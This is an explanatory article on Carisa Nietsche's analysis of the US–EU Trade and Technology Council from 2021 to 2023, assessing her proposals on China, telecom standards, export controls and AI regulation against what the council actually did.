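# Carisa Nietsche on the US–EU Trade and Technology Council and its record

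## What was the Trade and Technology Council, and what did Nietsche write about it?

The US–EU Trade and Technology Council (TTC) was a forum in which American cabinet members and European commissioners coordinated policy on trade and technology. The two sides announced it at their Brussels summit in June 2021, and its ministers met six times, the last in April 2024. It had no power to make binding rules. Carisa Nietsche, an analyst of US–European relations, followed the council at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, from its first meeting until September 2023. Her known work on it consists of three texts she wrote alone, two she co-wrote, and four podcast episodes she co-hosted.

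### Why both sides wanted it

The United States and the EU had tried similar initiatives before. Schneider-Petsinger (2022), in *Strengthening US–EU cooperation on trade and technology*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, lists a New Transatlantic Agenda in 1995, a Transatlantic Economic Partnership in 1998 and a Transatlantic Economic Council in 2007. Echikson and Lilkov, in *Transatlantic Trade & Technology*, a study of the TTC by two think tanks, write that the 2007 council failed because of small disagreements over Europe's refusal to let in American poultry and America's refusal to let in European low-voltage electrical appliances.

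The largest attempt was the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership (TTIP), a full free trade agreement that the two sides decided to pursue in 2013. The talks covered 27 chapters, from anti-corruption measures to intellectual property, and lasted more than three years. Trade unions, environmentalists and other campaign groups opposed the deal. European negotiators wanted protection for names such as Champagne and Parmesan. European critics warned that the deal would bring in large amounts of chlorinated chicken. Donald Trump ended the talks after he took office, then imposed tariffs and demanded that the EU open its markets to American farm goods. Jean-Claude Juncker, then president of the European Commission, averted a trade war by agreeing to buy American soybeans.

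The Commission feared a second Trump term. Echikson and Lilkov write that European officials first suggested a trade and technology council while Trump was still president, and that his administration ignored the invitation. Schneider-Petsinger dates the first proposal to December 2020, after Joe Biden's election. That month, Juncker's successor, Ursula von der Leyen, included the idea in a published agenda for relations with the new administration, and Biden accepted. The earlier suggestion may have been informal, which would explain the different dates.

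The US and the EU wanted somewhat different things from the council. Brussels liked the low stakes, since a council would keep communication open without touching food imports or threatening the EU's plans to regulate digital companies. Some American officials who had worked on earlier trade talks thought this unambitious. The Americans also presented the council as a tool to counter China, while the Europeans resisted anything that looked like "China bashing". The International Trade Administration's *U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council* lists "countering authoritarian influence in the digital and emerging technology space" as one of the official American goals, a phrase that covers China without naming it.

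The United States and the EU did share an interest in settling rules for new technologies before those rules became trade barriers. Their economies were also large enough for any common rule to matter elsewhere. By Schneider-Petsinger's figures, they produced 42 per cent of the world's GDP in 2021 and accounted for about 40 per cent of its trade. The timing was fairly good, too, because the two sides had settled a 17-year dispute over aircraft subsidies in the run-up to the first meeting, although Trump's tariffs on European steel were still in force when the ministers met.

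### How it worked

Five politicians chaired the council. The American chairs were Secretary of State Antony Blinken, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Trade Representative Katherine Tai. The European chairs were two members of the Commission, Margrethe Vestager, responsible for competition, and Valdis Dombrovskis, responsible for trade. Echikson and Lilkov think the lack of a single leader on each side was a mistake because it fragmented responsibility. Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market and the leading advocate of European "digital sovereignty", felt left out and ignored the forum.

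A ministerial meeting brought the co-chairs together and normally ended in a joint statement. Between these meetings officials did the work in ten working groups, each led jointly by the relevant American and European departments:

1. Technology standards
2. Climate and clean technology
3. Secure supply chains
4. Security and competitiveness of information and communication technology and services, such as telecoms networks
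5. Data governance and technology platforms
6. Misuse of technology that threatens security and human rights
7. Export controls on dual-use items, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses
8. Investment screening
9. Access to digital tools for small and medium-sized companies
10. Global trade challenges, including the practices of non-market economies

Schneider-Petsinger finds a connection to China in eight of the ten working groups. Four of the groups matter most for Nietsche's work, and in each of them the real decisions were made at least partly outside the council.

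A technical standard is an agreed specification that lets products work together or meet a set level of safety. Industry bodies, rather than governments, usually write these standards. Nietsche (2021), in *Opportunities for Transatlantic Cooperation on Technology Standards*, describes how this works in telecoms. Companies meet in bodies such as the 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), which sets most 5G standards. The company that develops a technology first is best placed to draft the specification. The participating companies then vote, and a majority is often enough to adopt it. In 2021 the leading companies in 3GPP were Qualcomm, Huawei, Nokia, Ericsson and Samsung. American and European officials in the first working group could therefore share information and encourage their own companies, but they could not write a 5G standard themselves.

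Export controls forbid the sale of certain goods and technologies abroad or require a licence for it. Governments base them partly on lists that they agree on in larger international groups. One such group, the Wassenaar Arrangement, covers dual-use technologies such as advanced semiconductors, but Just Security (2025) reports that Russia, a member, has begun to block proposals. A US president can impose controls quickly and alone. In the EU, national governments still largely decide export controls, and sanctions need the agreement of all 27 foreign ministers. The seventh working group could help the two sides coordinate their plans, but each side made its main decisions outside the group.

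Investment screening is a government's review of foreign investments for risks to national security. The Commission had even less power here, because national security is the responsibility of the EU's member states. The eighth group exchanged information on investment flows and good screening practice.

The supply chain group worked mainly on semiconductors. Chips are often designed, fabricated, packaged and tested in different countries, several of them outside the United States and the EU, so the two sides could see only part of the supply chain by comparing their own shortages and subsidies.

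Nothing the ministers agreed was enforceable. TTIP would have produced a treaty, which needs a negotiating mandate at the start and ratification at the end. The council needed neither, so it was quicker to set up but gave Congress and the European Parliament less to scrutinise. Schneider-Petsinger points out that a cooperation forum is also poorly suited to bargains in which one side gives way on one issue to gain on another. She adds that success is hard to define without a signed agreement to measure it against. Any verdict on the council, including Nietsche's, therefore depends on the measure chosen.

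The governments also kept several of their worst disputes out of the council so that these would not disrupt its other work. They discussed competition policy for technology companies in a separate dialogue, set up in the same month as the council. They also negotiated transfers of personal data separately, even though the council's fifth working group dealt with data governance. Corporate tax stayed mainly with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the G20. When the American subsidies in the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 angered the Europeans, a special task force took up that dispute.

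The six ministerial meetings were:

- Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania: 29 September 2021
- Paris-Saclay, France: 15–16 May 2022
- College Park, Maryland: 5 December 2022
- Luleå, Sweden: 30–31 May 2023
- Washington, DC: 30 January 2024
- Leuven, Belgium: 4–5 April 2024

The council planned to meet every six months, but the gaps between meetings ranged from about two months to eight. Echikson and Lilkov still found the pace too fast for the substance. They wrote that each meeting set off a rush of activity and produced a long statement full of small announcements, and that officials then had little time to reflect before preparing the next one.

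### Nietsche's career

Nietsche wrote about the council as an associate fellow in the Transatlantic Security Program at CNAS. Her work there covered relations between Europe and China, transatlantic technology policy, and threats to democracy in Europe, according to CNAS's *Carisa Nietsche*. She has a master's degree in German and European studies from Georgetown University. Before joining CNAS, she worked on the Brookings Institution's communications team and interned at the European Parliament and in the State Department office that handles EU affairs.

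From 2023 to 2026, Nietsche was an Arctic policy adviser at the Pentagon, working on Arctic defence, cooperation with allies and policy on Greenland. She is now a senior analyst at Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, where she covers telecommunications, technology infrastructure and emerging markets. She is also an adjunct at CNAS.

### Her texts and podcast episodes on the council

The podcast episodes below are all from *Brussels Sprouts*, the CNAS programme on transatlantic affairs.

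- 30 September 2021: *The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council Has the Potential...*, a CNAS commentary on the Pittsburgh meeting. Written alone.
- 22 October 2021: *The Trade and Technology Council, with Tyson Barker and Frances Burwell*, a podcast episode. Co-hosted with Jim Townsend.
- November 2021: *Opportunities for Transatlantic Cooperation on Technology Standards*, a policy brief. Written alone.
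- 20 May 2022: *Unpacking the Transatlantic Technology Council, with Fran Burwell and Tyson Barker*, a podcast episode. Co-hosted with Andrea Kendall-Taylor.
- 30 August 2022: *Lighting the Path*, a CNAS report. Co-written with Emily Jin, Hannah Kelley, Emily Kilcrease, Megan Lamberth, Martijn Rasser and Alexandra Seymour.
- 9 December 2022: *Decoding Round 3 of the Trade and Technology Council*, a podcast episode. Co-hosted with Andrea Kendall-Taylor.
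- 9 June 2023: *Did the TTC Deliver with Fran Burwell and Tyson Barker*, a podcast episode. Co-hosted with Jim Townsend.
- September 2023: *The Case for an Alliance of Semiconductor Producing Nations*, an article in The Diplomat. Written alone.
- 27 September 2023: *Operationalizing the United States, EU, and India Tech Triangle*, an article in Tech Policy Press. Co-written with Raquel Jorge of the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank.

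Of the pieces listed, only Nietsche's commentary of September 2021 is entirely about the council. In it, she welcomed the Pittsburgh meeting as a first step towards a remade partnership. Her brief on standards mentions the council in one sentence of the introduction. In The Diplomat she mentions it twice, first as one of several groupings with too few members and then for its work on making chip subsidies more transparent. Her article with Jorge discusses the council at greater length but is mainly about India.

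*Lighting the Path* has seven authors, including Nietsche, so none of its recommendations is hers alone. Only one recommendation in its summary names the council. The paper came out of a year-long CNAS project partly funded by the US Air Force, according to CNAS's *Developing a Transatlantic Technology Strategy*. The brief on standards carries only Nietsche's name, but some of its ideas come from earlier joint work. For all three of its recommendations on international organisations, she cites *Charting a Transatlantic Course to Address China*, an October 2020 report she wrote with Julianne Smith, Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Ellison Laskowski before the council existed.

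The podcast is weaker evidence of what Nietsche thought, because she hosted it and the assessments were her guests'. An episode followed each of the first four ministerial meetings, with the same two guests, Tyson Barker, then of the German Council on Foreign Relations, and Frances Burwell of the Atlantic Council. The notes to the June 2023 episode list Barker as a senior adviser at the State Department, whose head co-chaired the council, so he was not a detached observer throughout. The same notes contain the remark that the earlier meetings had "failed to produce concrete results", but they are unsigned, and nothing ties the remark to Nietsche.

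Her biographies also list Politico Europe, Foreign Policy and TechCrunch among the outlets that have published her analysis. Her one known Foreign Policy article, *Washington's Anti-Huawei Tactics Need a Reboot In Europe* (2020), is about Chinese 5G equipment and appeared more than a year before the council's launch. She has no known articles about the council in Politico Europe or TechCrunch.

No comment by Nietsche on the council has turned up from after September 2023, so her known record stops before the Washington and Leuven meetings. She moved to the Pentagon that year, which probably explains the silence, since serving defence officials rarely publish their own views on policy.

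## What did she want from the council, and how did she judge its first meeting?

Nietsche wanted the council to put relations between the United States and Europe on a new footing, as she wrote in her CNAS commentary of 30 September 2021, *The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council Has the Potential*. Her assessment in October was cooler, and she judged the first meeting a good start that produced little concrete policy.

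The commentary begins with the poor state of the alliance. Earlier that month, Australia had dropped a contract worth tens of billions of dollars for French submarines and joined AUKUS, a defence pact with the United States and Britain. The Americans had also just left Afghanistan in what Nietsche called a "bungled" withdrawal. Europeans had hoped that Biden would repair the damage of the Trump years, but she wrote that his talk about the importance of allies was "ringing hollow".

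France had tried to postpone the Pittsburgh meeting over AUKUS. Its minister for European affairs, Clément Beaune, complained that an ally had broken its word, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Europe Mulls French Request to Delay Trade, Tech Talks With U.S*. Some other EU countries resisted because they thought a delay would hurt Europe itself. The meeting went ahead on time, and Nietsche made two demands of Washington.

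### Play down China, and consult

Nietsche's first demand was that the council play down China. Competition with China was the Biden administration's top priority, but two Commission officials had said before the meeting that "The TTC is not a dialogue on China." Nietsche also cited a survey by the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, which found that at least half of voters in every country it covered wanted their government to stay neutral in a conflict between the United States and China. She therefore approved of a joint statement without "a single mention of China". She argued that an anti-China framing would have delayed work on the issues that would make both sides more competitive with China.

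She was right about the wording. The word "China" appears nowhere in the White House's *U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council Inaugural Joint Statement* (2021), including its five annexes. But the ministers described Chinese practices at length, listing forced technology transfer, state-sponsored theft of intellectual property and subsidies channelled through state-owned companies. They also objected to the "civil-military fusion policies of certain actors", meaning the use of civilian research and companies for military ends, and to "authoritarian governments" that were testing social scoring systems. The South China Morning Post's *US, EU meet to forge trade and tech alliance* called China "a clear focus" of the council. European officials told the newspaper that they already had separate talks with Washington about China, and that they wanted to be for something rather than against somebody.

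Some of these passages became sharper during drafting. In an internal draft from the U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council (2021), the complaint about civil-military fusion was that it made risks harder to assess objectively. The final version adds that it undermines "security interests". The ministers also gave the working group on the misuse of technology the new task of addressing social scoring. The two sides thus toughened the text even though they left out China's name, which supports Nietsche's argument.

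The day before the meeting, US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said in an interview carried by NBC Chicago that Washington needed Europe's help to slow Chinese innovation, and that the allies had to deny China the most advanced technology. Nietsche's praise for American restraint fits the joint statement but not this interview, which she did not discuss.

Second, she wanted Washington to consult the Europeans instead of negotiating with them. Some in Europe feared that the Americans would dictate the agenda. She cited a remark by Thierry Breton, the internal market commissioner, that the council was not a classical trade agreement of give and take. She expected the two sides to keep disagreeing about privacy, antitrust policy and the balance between regulation and innovation, and wrote, "And that's ok." In her view, they needed to agree just enough to work together on a joint industrial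 policy, leadership in key technologies, secure supply chains, and democratic rules for how people use technology.

The final statement's promise of consultation is weaker than the draft's. In the draft, the two sides "intend to hold" consultations, where appropriate, before either introduces export controls outside the multilateral groups. In the final version, they only "recognize the importance" of such consultations, "where appropriate and feasible". It is unclear who asked for the change, but it left Washington freer to act alone, the habit Nietsche wanted it to break.

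### Excluding Chinese firms without naming China

Nietsche thought the Europeans already had a way to deal with Chinese suppliers quietly. Under risk-based regulation, as she described it, Brussels develops criteria for measuring risk, assesses suppliers or uses of a technology against them, and then adopts rules to match. The criteria are the same for every country, but Chinese companies may do badly on them. For example, a Chinese telecoms company will have trouble if one criterion is whether a foreign government could force a supplier to hand over data. Nietsche wrote that this approach rarely bans Chinese companies outright but "often results in the de facto exclusion" of them. Her two examples were 5G networks and the EU AI Act.

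The 5G example is weaker than she made it sound. The EU's guidelines of January 2020 did not call for a de facto ban on Huawei and left the decisions to national governments, according to Fortune's *Europe opts against an outright Huawei ban* (2020). In the opening of her Foreign Policy article that April, which CNAS reproduces, Nietsche had written that American calls for a ban had won little support in most European capitals. She added that only a handful of countries wanted restrictions tougher than the EU guidelines, and that Britain had just decided to allow Huawei equipment on 35 per cent of its 5G networks. The risk-based approach gave governments grounds for excluding Huawei, but in early 2020, at least, most were not using them.

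The AI Act was still a proposal in 2021, so it had not excluded anyone. In her November brief on standards, Nietsche predicted that it would "de facto ban" Beijing's high-risk applications of AI, those that help to build a surveillance state and repress the Uighur minority. Her prediction was imprecise. The proposal subjected high-risk uses to a number of requirements, as the ministers noted in Pittsburgh, and a Chinese company that met them could still sell in Europe. An EU law also could not stop the Chinese police from using such systems at home.

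Beijing can also react strongly to neutral wording. When the German parliament discussed a ban on "untrustworthy" 5G suppliers, which named no country, China's ambassador threatened tariffs on German cars. Nietsche knew of this case because she co-wrote a report that describes it, *Charting a Transatlantic Course to Address China* (Smith, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues, 2020).

Analysts at the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a Berlin think tank, shared her broader view that Europeans would cooperate more readily on these terms. In *EU-US Trade and Technology Council will be a litmus test*, they argued that Brussels leans towards "technical, country-neutral instruments". They thought that practical work in the council could depoliticise the discussion of China and ease European reservations.

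### A contradiction, or a choice of words?

The October 2020 report, which CNAS published with the German Marshall Fund, another Washington think tank, is openly about competing with China. Nietsche and her co-authors wrote that competition between China and liberal democracies would shape the century, and that the United States and Europe had "no time to waste". Their recommendations appear under headings such as "Compete with China's digital infrastructure" and "Combat China's digital authoritarianism". They also proposed reviving the Transatlantic Economic Council, the 2007 forum, as part of this programme. In her standards brief, written two months after Pittsburgh, Nietsche again treats Beijing as the rival and urges the allies to "reclaim the agenda" from it.

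This is mostly consistent with her advice to play down China, which concerned diplomatic wording rather than the aim. She favored not naming China in Pittsburgh because she thought silence would help the allies compete with it. The tactic also appears in the 2020 report, in which Smith and colleagues observed that EU countries saw the American campaign against Huawei as self-interested and protectionist. They suggested that the United States assess the risks of Huawei's 5G equipment together with countries such as Poland, Estonia and Australia, which would "remove the toxicity" from the debate. They also advised both sides to stress the contrast between democracies and autocracies, and Nietsche later praised the Pittsburgh statement for doing so.

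The European officials objected to more than a word. The MERICS analysts wrote that the council would test whether Washington wanted a constructive partnership or merely an extension of its China policy. Nietsche saw it as both. A European official who read her three texts together could reasonably have concluded that "not a dialogue on China" described the council's press releases more accurately than its purpose.

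Others thought the council should confront China openly. After the council's third meeting, Nigel Cory of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank in Washington, made this case in *Latest US-EU TTC Is a Good Start, But Europe Should Do More* (2022). He welcomed a pledge to call out China's subsidies for medical devices and pointed out that China was supporting many other advanced industries in the same way.

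By May 2022 the governments had begun to name China. Their joint statement that month referred to it directly three times, by the consultancy APCO Worldwide's count, and the council continued to meet afterward. European attitudes were changing, partly because of China's support for Russia over Ukraine and its economic pressure on Lithuania, according to the Lowy Institute's *Required update EU-US trade tech council*. Nietsche's advice was sensible for September 2021, when France was looking for reasons to stay away, but European resistance to naming China was less fixed than she implied.

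### Europe's own divisions

Nietsche also wanted the 27 EU countries to align their positions with one another. The Commission had chosen to involve them in the joint statement, so they all had to agree on it. She mistakenly wrote that it did this through the European Council, where national leaders meet, though this does not affect her argument. The Commission involved them through the Council of the European Union, where national ministers meet. That body's *Draft EU-US Trade and Technology Council joint statement* (2021) describes how specialist committees discussed the meeting from June, how the countries' ambassadors then prepared the text, and how it went to ministers for approval.

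Her example was France, which she said had "attempted to hinder consensus" by objecting to parts of the draft. France would not accept the text when EU ambassadors met on the Monday before the council meeting, according to Bloomberg's *U.S.-EU Trade Meeting Faces Limits Amid French Objections* (2021). Blenkinsop and Siebold (2021) reported France's two main complaints for Reuters in *U.S.-EU tech trade summit clouded by French reservations*. France wanted to delete a reference to a second meeting in spring 2022, when it would be electing a president, and a passage that described the EU and the United States as dependent on each other for semiconductors. One diplomat described "a consensus minus one," with France the only holdout.

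The talks lasted until late on Tuesday. Negotiators removed the date and shifted the semiconductor passage towards short-term supply problems, and EU ministers cleared the text on Wednesday, the day of the Pittsburgh meeting, according to Arab News' *EU backs U.S. tech trade declaration after French concerns* (2021). France got more than Nietsche's word "attempted" suggests, although an annex still refers to "significant mutual dependencies" in semiconductors.

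Several countries besides France asked for changes, some of them to protect the EU's freedom to regulate, Bloomberg's sources said. Tyson Barker, who discussed the Pittsburgh meeting on Nietsche's podcast in October, wrote that Berlin had tacitly supported the French effort to derail it. Diplomats told Reuters that France's objections had less to do with the submarines than with its belief in European autonomy. If so, the consultation Nietsche asked of Washington could ease anger over AUKUS but not remove those objections, because it could not settle how far the Europeans wanted to depend on the United States.

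Her larger goal was to join "the United States' innovation leadership and Europe's regulatory power" in a common democratic agenda for technology. The idea is attractive because each side would supply what the other lacks, but European regulation was also one of the main things they quarrelled about. In the 2020 report, Nietsche and her co-authors had written that Europe, without technology companies to rival Amazon or Facebook, was using regulation to gain influence, and that this often put it in conflict with the United States. The partners could discuss regulation in general at the council, but the Commission excluded the EU laws then under negotiation. These included the rules that American companies minded most, among them the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest online platforms.

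### Her verdict in October

In *Key takeaways from the inaugural EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council meeting*, Nietsche (2021) discussed the Pittsburgh meeting for Encompass, a website on European affairs. This was her second piece entirely about the council. She is known to have written four texts alone that deal with it, including a later standards brief and a 2023 article in The Diplomat. She found "no fireworks" and "few tactical policy recommendations" but thought the joint statement was a useful list of priorities. The main ones were semiconductors, trustworthy AI, and the protection of critical technologies through investment screening and export controls. On semiconductors, she warned against a subsidy race.

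The statement supports her judgment. Most of it consists of intentions to share information, discuss or explore. The only future date it gives is 27 October 2021, for an online event about export controls. Stephen Olson, a former American trade negotiator, was harsher in the Hinrich Foundation's *US-EU Trade and Tech Council reveals transatlantic fissures* (2021). He wrote that the two sides had managed to agree only to "exchange information" on China's most controversial practices.

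Nietsche was most positive about investment screening. Over the previous year, she wrote, cooperation had consisted of advice on how EU countries could set up screening systems. Most of them now had one, so the ministers were right to take the next step and share information about critical technologies. Barker put the number at 19 of the 27. In the annex on the subject, the ministers planned regular exchanges on three matters:

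- investment trends that affect security, including the industries concerned, where the money comes from and the types of deal
- good practice in analysing and reducing risks, with a focus on sensitive technologies and personal data
- the full range of policy tools for dealing with a particular technology

This was progress, but it fell short of what she had called for a year earlier. The 2020 report recommended regular talks between government agencies to coordinate screening decisions, and more intelligence sharing. The annex does not commit either side to discussing particular investments. Barker (2021), in *TTC Lift-off*, called the agreement a good start but urged EU countries and Washington to share information on specific cases, ideally before formal investigations began.

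Alexander Wirth and Anna Synakh of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) in Washington were less satisfied with the meeting as a whole and called it "a patchy launch". They complained that the ministers had ignored or sidestepped data transfers, competition with China, the gig economy, the liability of online platforms and long-term cooperation on semiconductors. They disagreed with Nietsche most sharply over China, seeing the omission she had praised as a failure to offer a coherent alternative to digital authoritarianism. They noted that China's foreign minister had praised the EU the day before the meeting for not embracing a "new cold war". They also thought the Quad (the United States, Japan, India and Australia) had made stronger commitments on technology five days before the meeting.

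Some of these complaints are too demanding for a first meeting. For example, the two sides had deliberately left data transfers to separate talks. The complaint about semiconductors is stronger, because the ministers had planned to do more there and France stopped them.

Barker's verdict was closer to Nietsche's. "The pieces are all there," he wrote, "but some assembly is still required." Like her, he thought it right that the council was not an anti-China alliance, and he worried about France. But he was more specific about what should happen next. He wanted a short list of strategic but tangible results, and he expected the spring meeting to show whether France supported the council. Nietsche wrote that the next few months would set the tone for decades, but she did not say what she would count as success by the ministers' second meeting.

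## What did she propose on standards, AI and export controls, and what was done?

Nietsche gave the council practical advice in two short texts from the weeks after the Pittsburgh meeting. Her Encompass commentary, which CNAS dates to 11 October 2021, discusses AI, data privacy and export controls. Her November brief covers standards and has a longer list of ideas on AI. It was a background paper for a working group at the Transatlantic Leadership Network, a Washington think tank. Governments later took several steps similar to her proposals, though nothing shows that they acted on her advice.

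### 6G and joint voting

In telecoms, Nietsche's first proposal, a fairly uncontroversial one, was that the allies spend more on research into 6G, the next generation of mobile networks, so that their companies could draft its standards. In May 2022 the ministers promised to exchange information on 6G research and explore joint work (*U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council*, 2022). This fell short of the extra money she had asked for.

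Her second, more contentious proposal was for Washington and the EU to encourage their companies to vote together in bodies such as 3GPP "for the best standard, regardless of country of origin". She wrote that Beijing often directs its companies to vote as a bloc, which helps Chinese drafts that are often not the best technically. Hamilton, in *Promoting U.S.-EU Coordination and Cooperation on Technology Standards*, repeated the proposal almost word for word for the same working group, adding "where possible".

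But 3GPP rarely votes on technical questions. Under its *Third Generation Partnership Project Working Procedures* (2024), technical groups must first try to reach consensus, and the chair can call a vote only if they fail. A proposal then needs 71 per cent of the votes cast, whereas Nietsche wrote of a majority. *Mapping the International 5G Standards Landscape and How It Impacts U.S. Strategy* (2021), a paper from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, reports only about five technical votes in two years, one of which was cancelled.

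The same paper's membership figures suggest that a Chinese takeover by voting would be difficult. Of 3GPP's 710 members, 128 had joined through China's standards association and 10 Chinese members had joined through the European one, together about a fifth of the total. If every member voted, this group could not pass a proposal alone or block one, since blocking takes more than 29 per cent. Turnout could change the balance, because companies lose their vote if they miss too many meetings, and sending one engineer costs around $300,000 a year.

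The best-known evidence of Chinese bloc voting is a 3GPP dispute over error-correcting codes, which let a device repair data damaged in transmission. Lenovo first backed LDPC codes, which Qualcomm favoured, then switched to Huawei's choice, polar codes. Lenovo's founder, Liu Chuanzhi, wrote that Chinese companies "should be united". ITIF read this as a promise to follow the Chinese government's wishes.

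China Policy's *global 5G standards* reports that Huang Ying, a Lenovo vice president, disputed this reading. Huang said that many Chinese and foreign companies had supported LDPC alongside Lenovo, that the debates were mainly about company interests, and that the industry finally agreed to use both codes in different situations. As a Lenovo executive, Huang has an obvious reason to play down politics, but the compromise was not much of a victory for Beijing.

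ITIF still considered bloc voting a serious danger. It advised allied governments to expose the tactic but not copy it, because copying could split global standards into rival national ones. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) found that American trade associations also wanted standards to remain industry-led and consensus-based.

Nietsche's proposal is also hard to put into practice. Companies need little government coordination to vote for the best standard whatever its origin, and voting as their governments ask is what she objected to in China. American and European companies also compete with each other. In the 2G and 3G eras, American networks used Qualcomm's technology while Europe required Ericsson's. Large royalties depend on such choices. In 2017 Qualcomm stood to earn up to $16.25 on each 5G handset and Ericsson $5. Competition law may be another obstacle, and 3GPP reminds participants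 of it at the start of every technical meeting.

The Commission then made cooperation harder. In February 2022 it proposed to take away foreign companies' votes on some decisions at the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), according to ITIF's *How the EU Is Using Technology Standards as a Protectionist Tool*. The Commission wanted to prevent "undue influence" on standards that support EU law. ETSI replied that this had never happened. The plan did not change the voting rules of 3GPP, but American companies could reasonably question voting with partners there who wanted to limit their votes at ETSI.

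The council settled for exchanging information. In May 2022 it set up the Strategic Standardisation Information mechanism, in which each side named contact points to alert the other to new work in international standards bodies. The two sides could also explore "coordinated action" if that work threatened their interests or values. The first subjects were 3D printing and chargers for heavy electric vehicles, which are useful but have little to do with the contest with Huawei. Exchanging information suits industry-led bodies better than joint voting does, because companies get early warning and still decide for themselves.

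Washington has since issued a "Call to Action for 6G Leadership and Security", which sets out US priorities for 6G. The document cannot override 3GPP's procedures but could politicise them, according to the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *How NTIA “Call to Action for 6G Leadership and Security” might influence*.

### Working beside blacklisted companies

Nietsche's best proposal on standards was to exempt work on them from American export controls. Her example was Nokia, a member of the O-RAN Alliance, which writes standards for open radio access networks. A radio access network is the antennas and other equipment that connect phones to an operator. Operators usually buy all of it from one supplier, but open networks let them combine equipment from several.

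In 2021 Nokia told the O-RAN Alliance that it had "no choice but to suspend" its technical work, according to RCR Wireless' *Nokia pauses work with O-RAN Alliance, citing national security concerns*. It feared penalties for working with Kindroid, Phytium and Inspur, three Chinese members under American restrictions. Nokia resumed work after the alliance changed its documents and procedures, according to TechRadar's *Nokia resumes work with the O-RAN Alliance*. Nietsche thought a one-off fix was not enough, and wanted the Commerce Department to let companies take full part in standards bodies alongside all Chinese participants.

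The obvious objection is that meetings could become a way to pass technology to companies that Washington has blacklisted. The department tried to manage this risk by exempting only some technology. It changed its rules in stages, which the Federal Register (2024) sets out:

- **May 2019:** The department put Huawei on the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods or technology. A temporary licence let American companies keep working on 5G standards with Huawei.
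- **June 2020:** A new rule let companies release low-level technology to Huawei in standards bodies. It did not cover other listed companies.
- **September 2022:** The department extended the exemption to many other listed organisations. It left out those listed under certain special provisions, a group that grew by more than 400 after June 2020.
- **July 2024:** The department closed this gap and made clear that the exemption also covered work on standards already in print, such as testing whether products comply.

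Much of the trouble came from the 2020 rule. Because it covered only Huawei, companies stopped sharing information when other listed companies were present, and standards bodies began to see the United States as a poor place to meet. One organisation told the department that its lawyers would probably keep it out of any meeting that a listed company might attend.

By 2024 officials had concluded that losing American influence over standards was a far greater danger than releasing low-level technology. ITIF had made the same recommendation as Nietsche in November 2021, and so had Hamilton. The department credited industry comments and talks between agencies. The exemption is also narrower than the one she wanted, covering only less sensitive technology and software, plus certain encryption.

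### UN elections and connected devices

Nietsche also urged the allies to compete to lead UN bodies, especially the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which had a Chinese secretary-general. In her view, Beijing had filled a gap the United States left during the Trump years. She wanted the allies to agree on candidates, campaign for them together and create career tracks for technical experts at the UN. Her model was the election at the World Intellectual Property Organization, where the allies had helped a Singaporean candidate defeat Beijing's.

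The American candidate, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, won the ITU post in September 2022. Kratz and Seaman (2023), in *Strengthening US-EU Cooperation on Technical Standards in an Era of Strategic Competition*, counted the joint effort in the ITU elections among the successes of the council's standards work. But her opponent was Russian, and Russia had invaded Ukraine seven months earlier, so the vote did little to test the joint effort against China. The post also matters less for mobile standards than Nietsche's emphasis suggests, because companies do most of the detailed work in 3GPP. For 5G, most participants correctly assumed that the ITU would accept what 3GPP submitted.

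She proposed common security rules across all industries for connected devices, such as cameras and household appliances. A 2020 American law covered only devices sold to the federal government, while the European standards body ETSI had published a standard for consumer products that year. She wanted the United States to learn from Europe, and both sides to regulate how companies behave as well as what they sell, for example by requiring a procedure for reporting security flaws. In May 2022 the ministers listed connected devices only as an area they might explore.

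### One approach to AI

American AI rules differed by industry and by state, which Nietsche thought made cooperation with Europe harder. In her November brief, she called for a single American approach based on risk. In October, she had proposed that the United States try to align its AI Risk Management Framework with the EU AI Act. She considered closer rules critical to countering authoritarian uses of AI.

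The framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary guidance on how organisations can identify and reduce the risks of their AI systems, whereas the AI Act is a law with penalties. NIST could adopt European definitions and ways of measuring risk, but only Congress or the states could create European-style legal duties for American companies.

Both governments had also promised to keep control of their own rules. The Transatlantic Leadership Network's *Building a Transatlantic Consensus on AI Governance* (2023) argues that this made rapid convergence through the council unlikely. Nietsche's version of convergence was particularly hard to win support for in Washington because it meant the US moving towards a European law that was still a proposal.

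The council's main answer was its AI Roadmap of December 2022, the U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council's *TTC Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI* (2022). The two sides planned to set up three expert groups:

1. **Terms:** compare how the two sides define words such as "risk", and work towards shared meanings.
2. **Standards and tools:** find international standards to work on together, and build a public collection of methods for measuring whether an AI system is trustworthy.
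3. **Risks:** track existing and new dangers, using reports of incidents, and develop compatible tests.

This was a sensible part of what Nietsche wanted, since a company that tests an AI system for bias could in principle use the same method on both sides of the Atlantic. The officials left the harder matters open, acknowledging different views on who should assess risks, who should be legally responsible for managing them, and how much should be voluntary. They also specified that the shared collection of methods would not limit either side's regulation. In May 2023 the ministers again endorsed a risk-based approach in their *U.S. EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2023).

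The roadmap does not include the joint regulatory sandboxes that Nietsche proposed. A regulatory sandbox is a closed setting in which companies test a product under a regulator's supervision. She thought shared sandboxes would keep the US and EU systems from diverging, and suggested learning from Norway, which had recently set up its own. But a sandbox normally helps a company comply with a particular law, and the United States had no counterpart to the AI Act. Brookings' *The EU and US diverge on AI regulation* has the more workable suggestion that each side share what it learns from its own AI sandboxes.

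EU and US laws on AI still differ widely. According to the German Marshall Fund (2024), the EU had adopted the AI Act by November 2024, while the main American measure was Biden's 2023 executive order. Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Nietsche criticised the patchwork of American rules, which, according to the National Taxpayers Union's *Developing a Flexible, Innovation-Focused US Approach to AI Governance*, could fragment further as state legislatures continue to propose their own AI laws.

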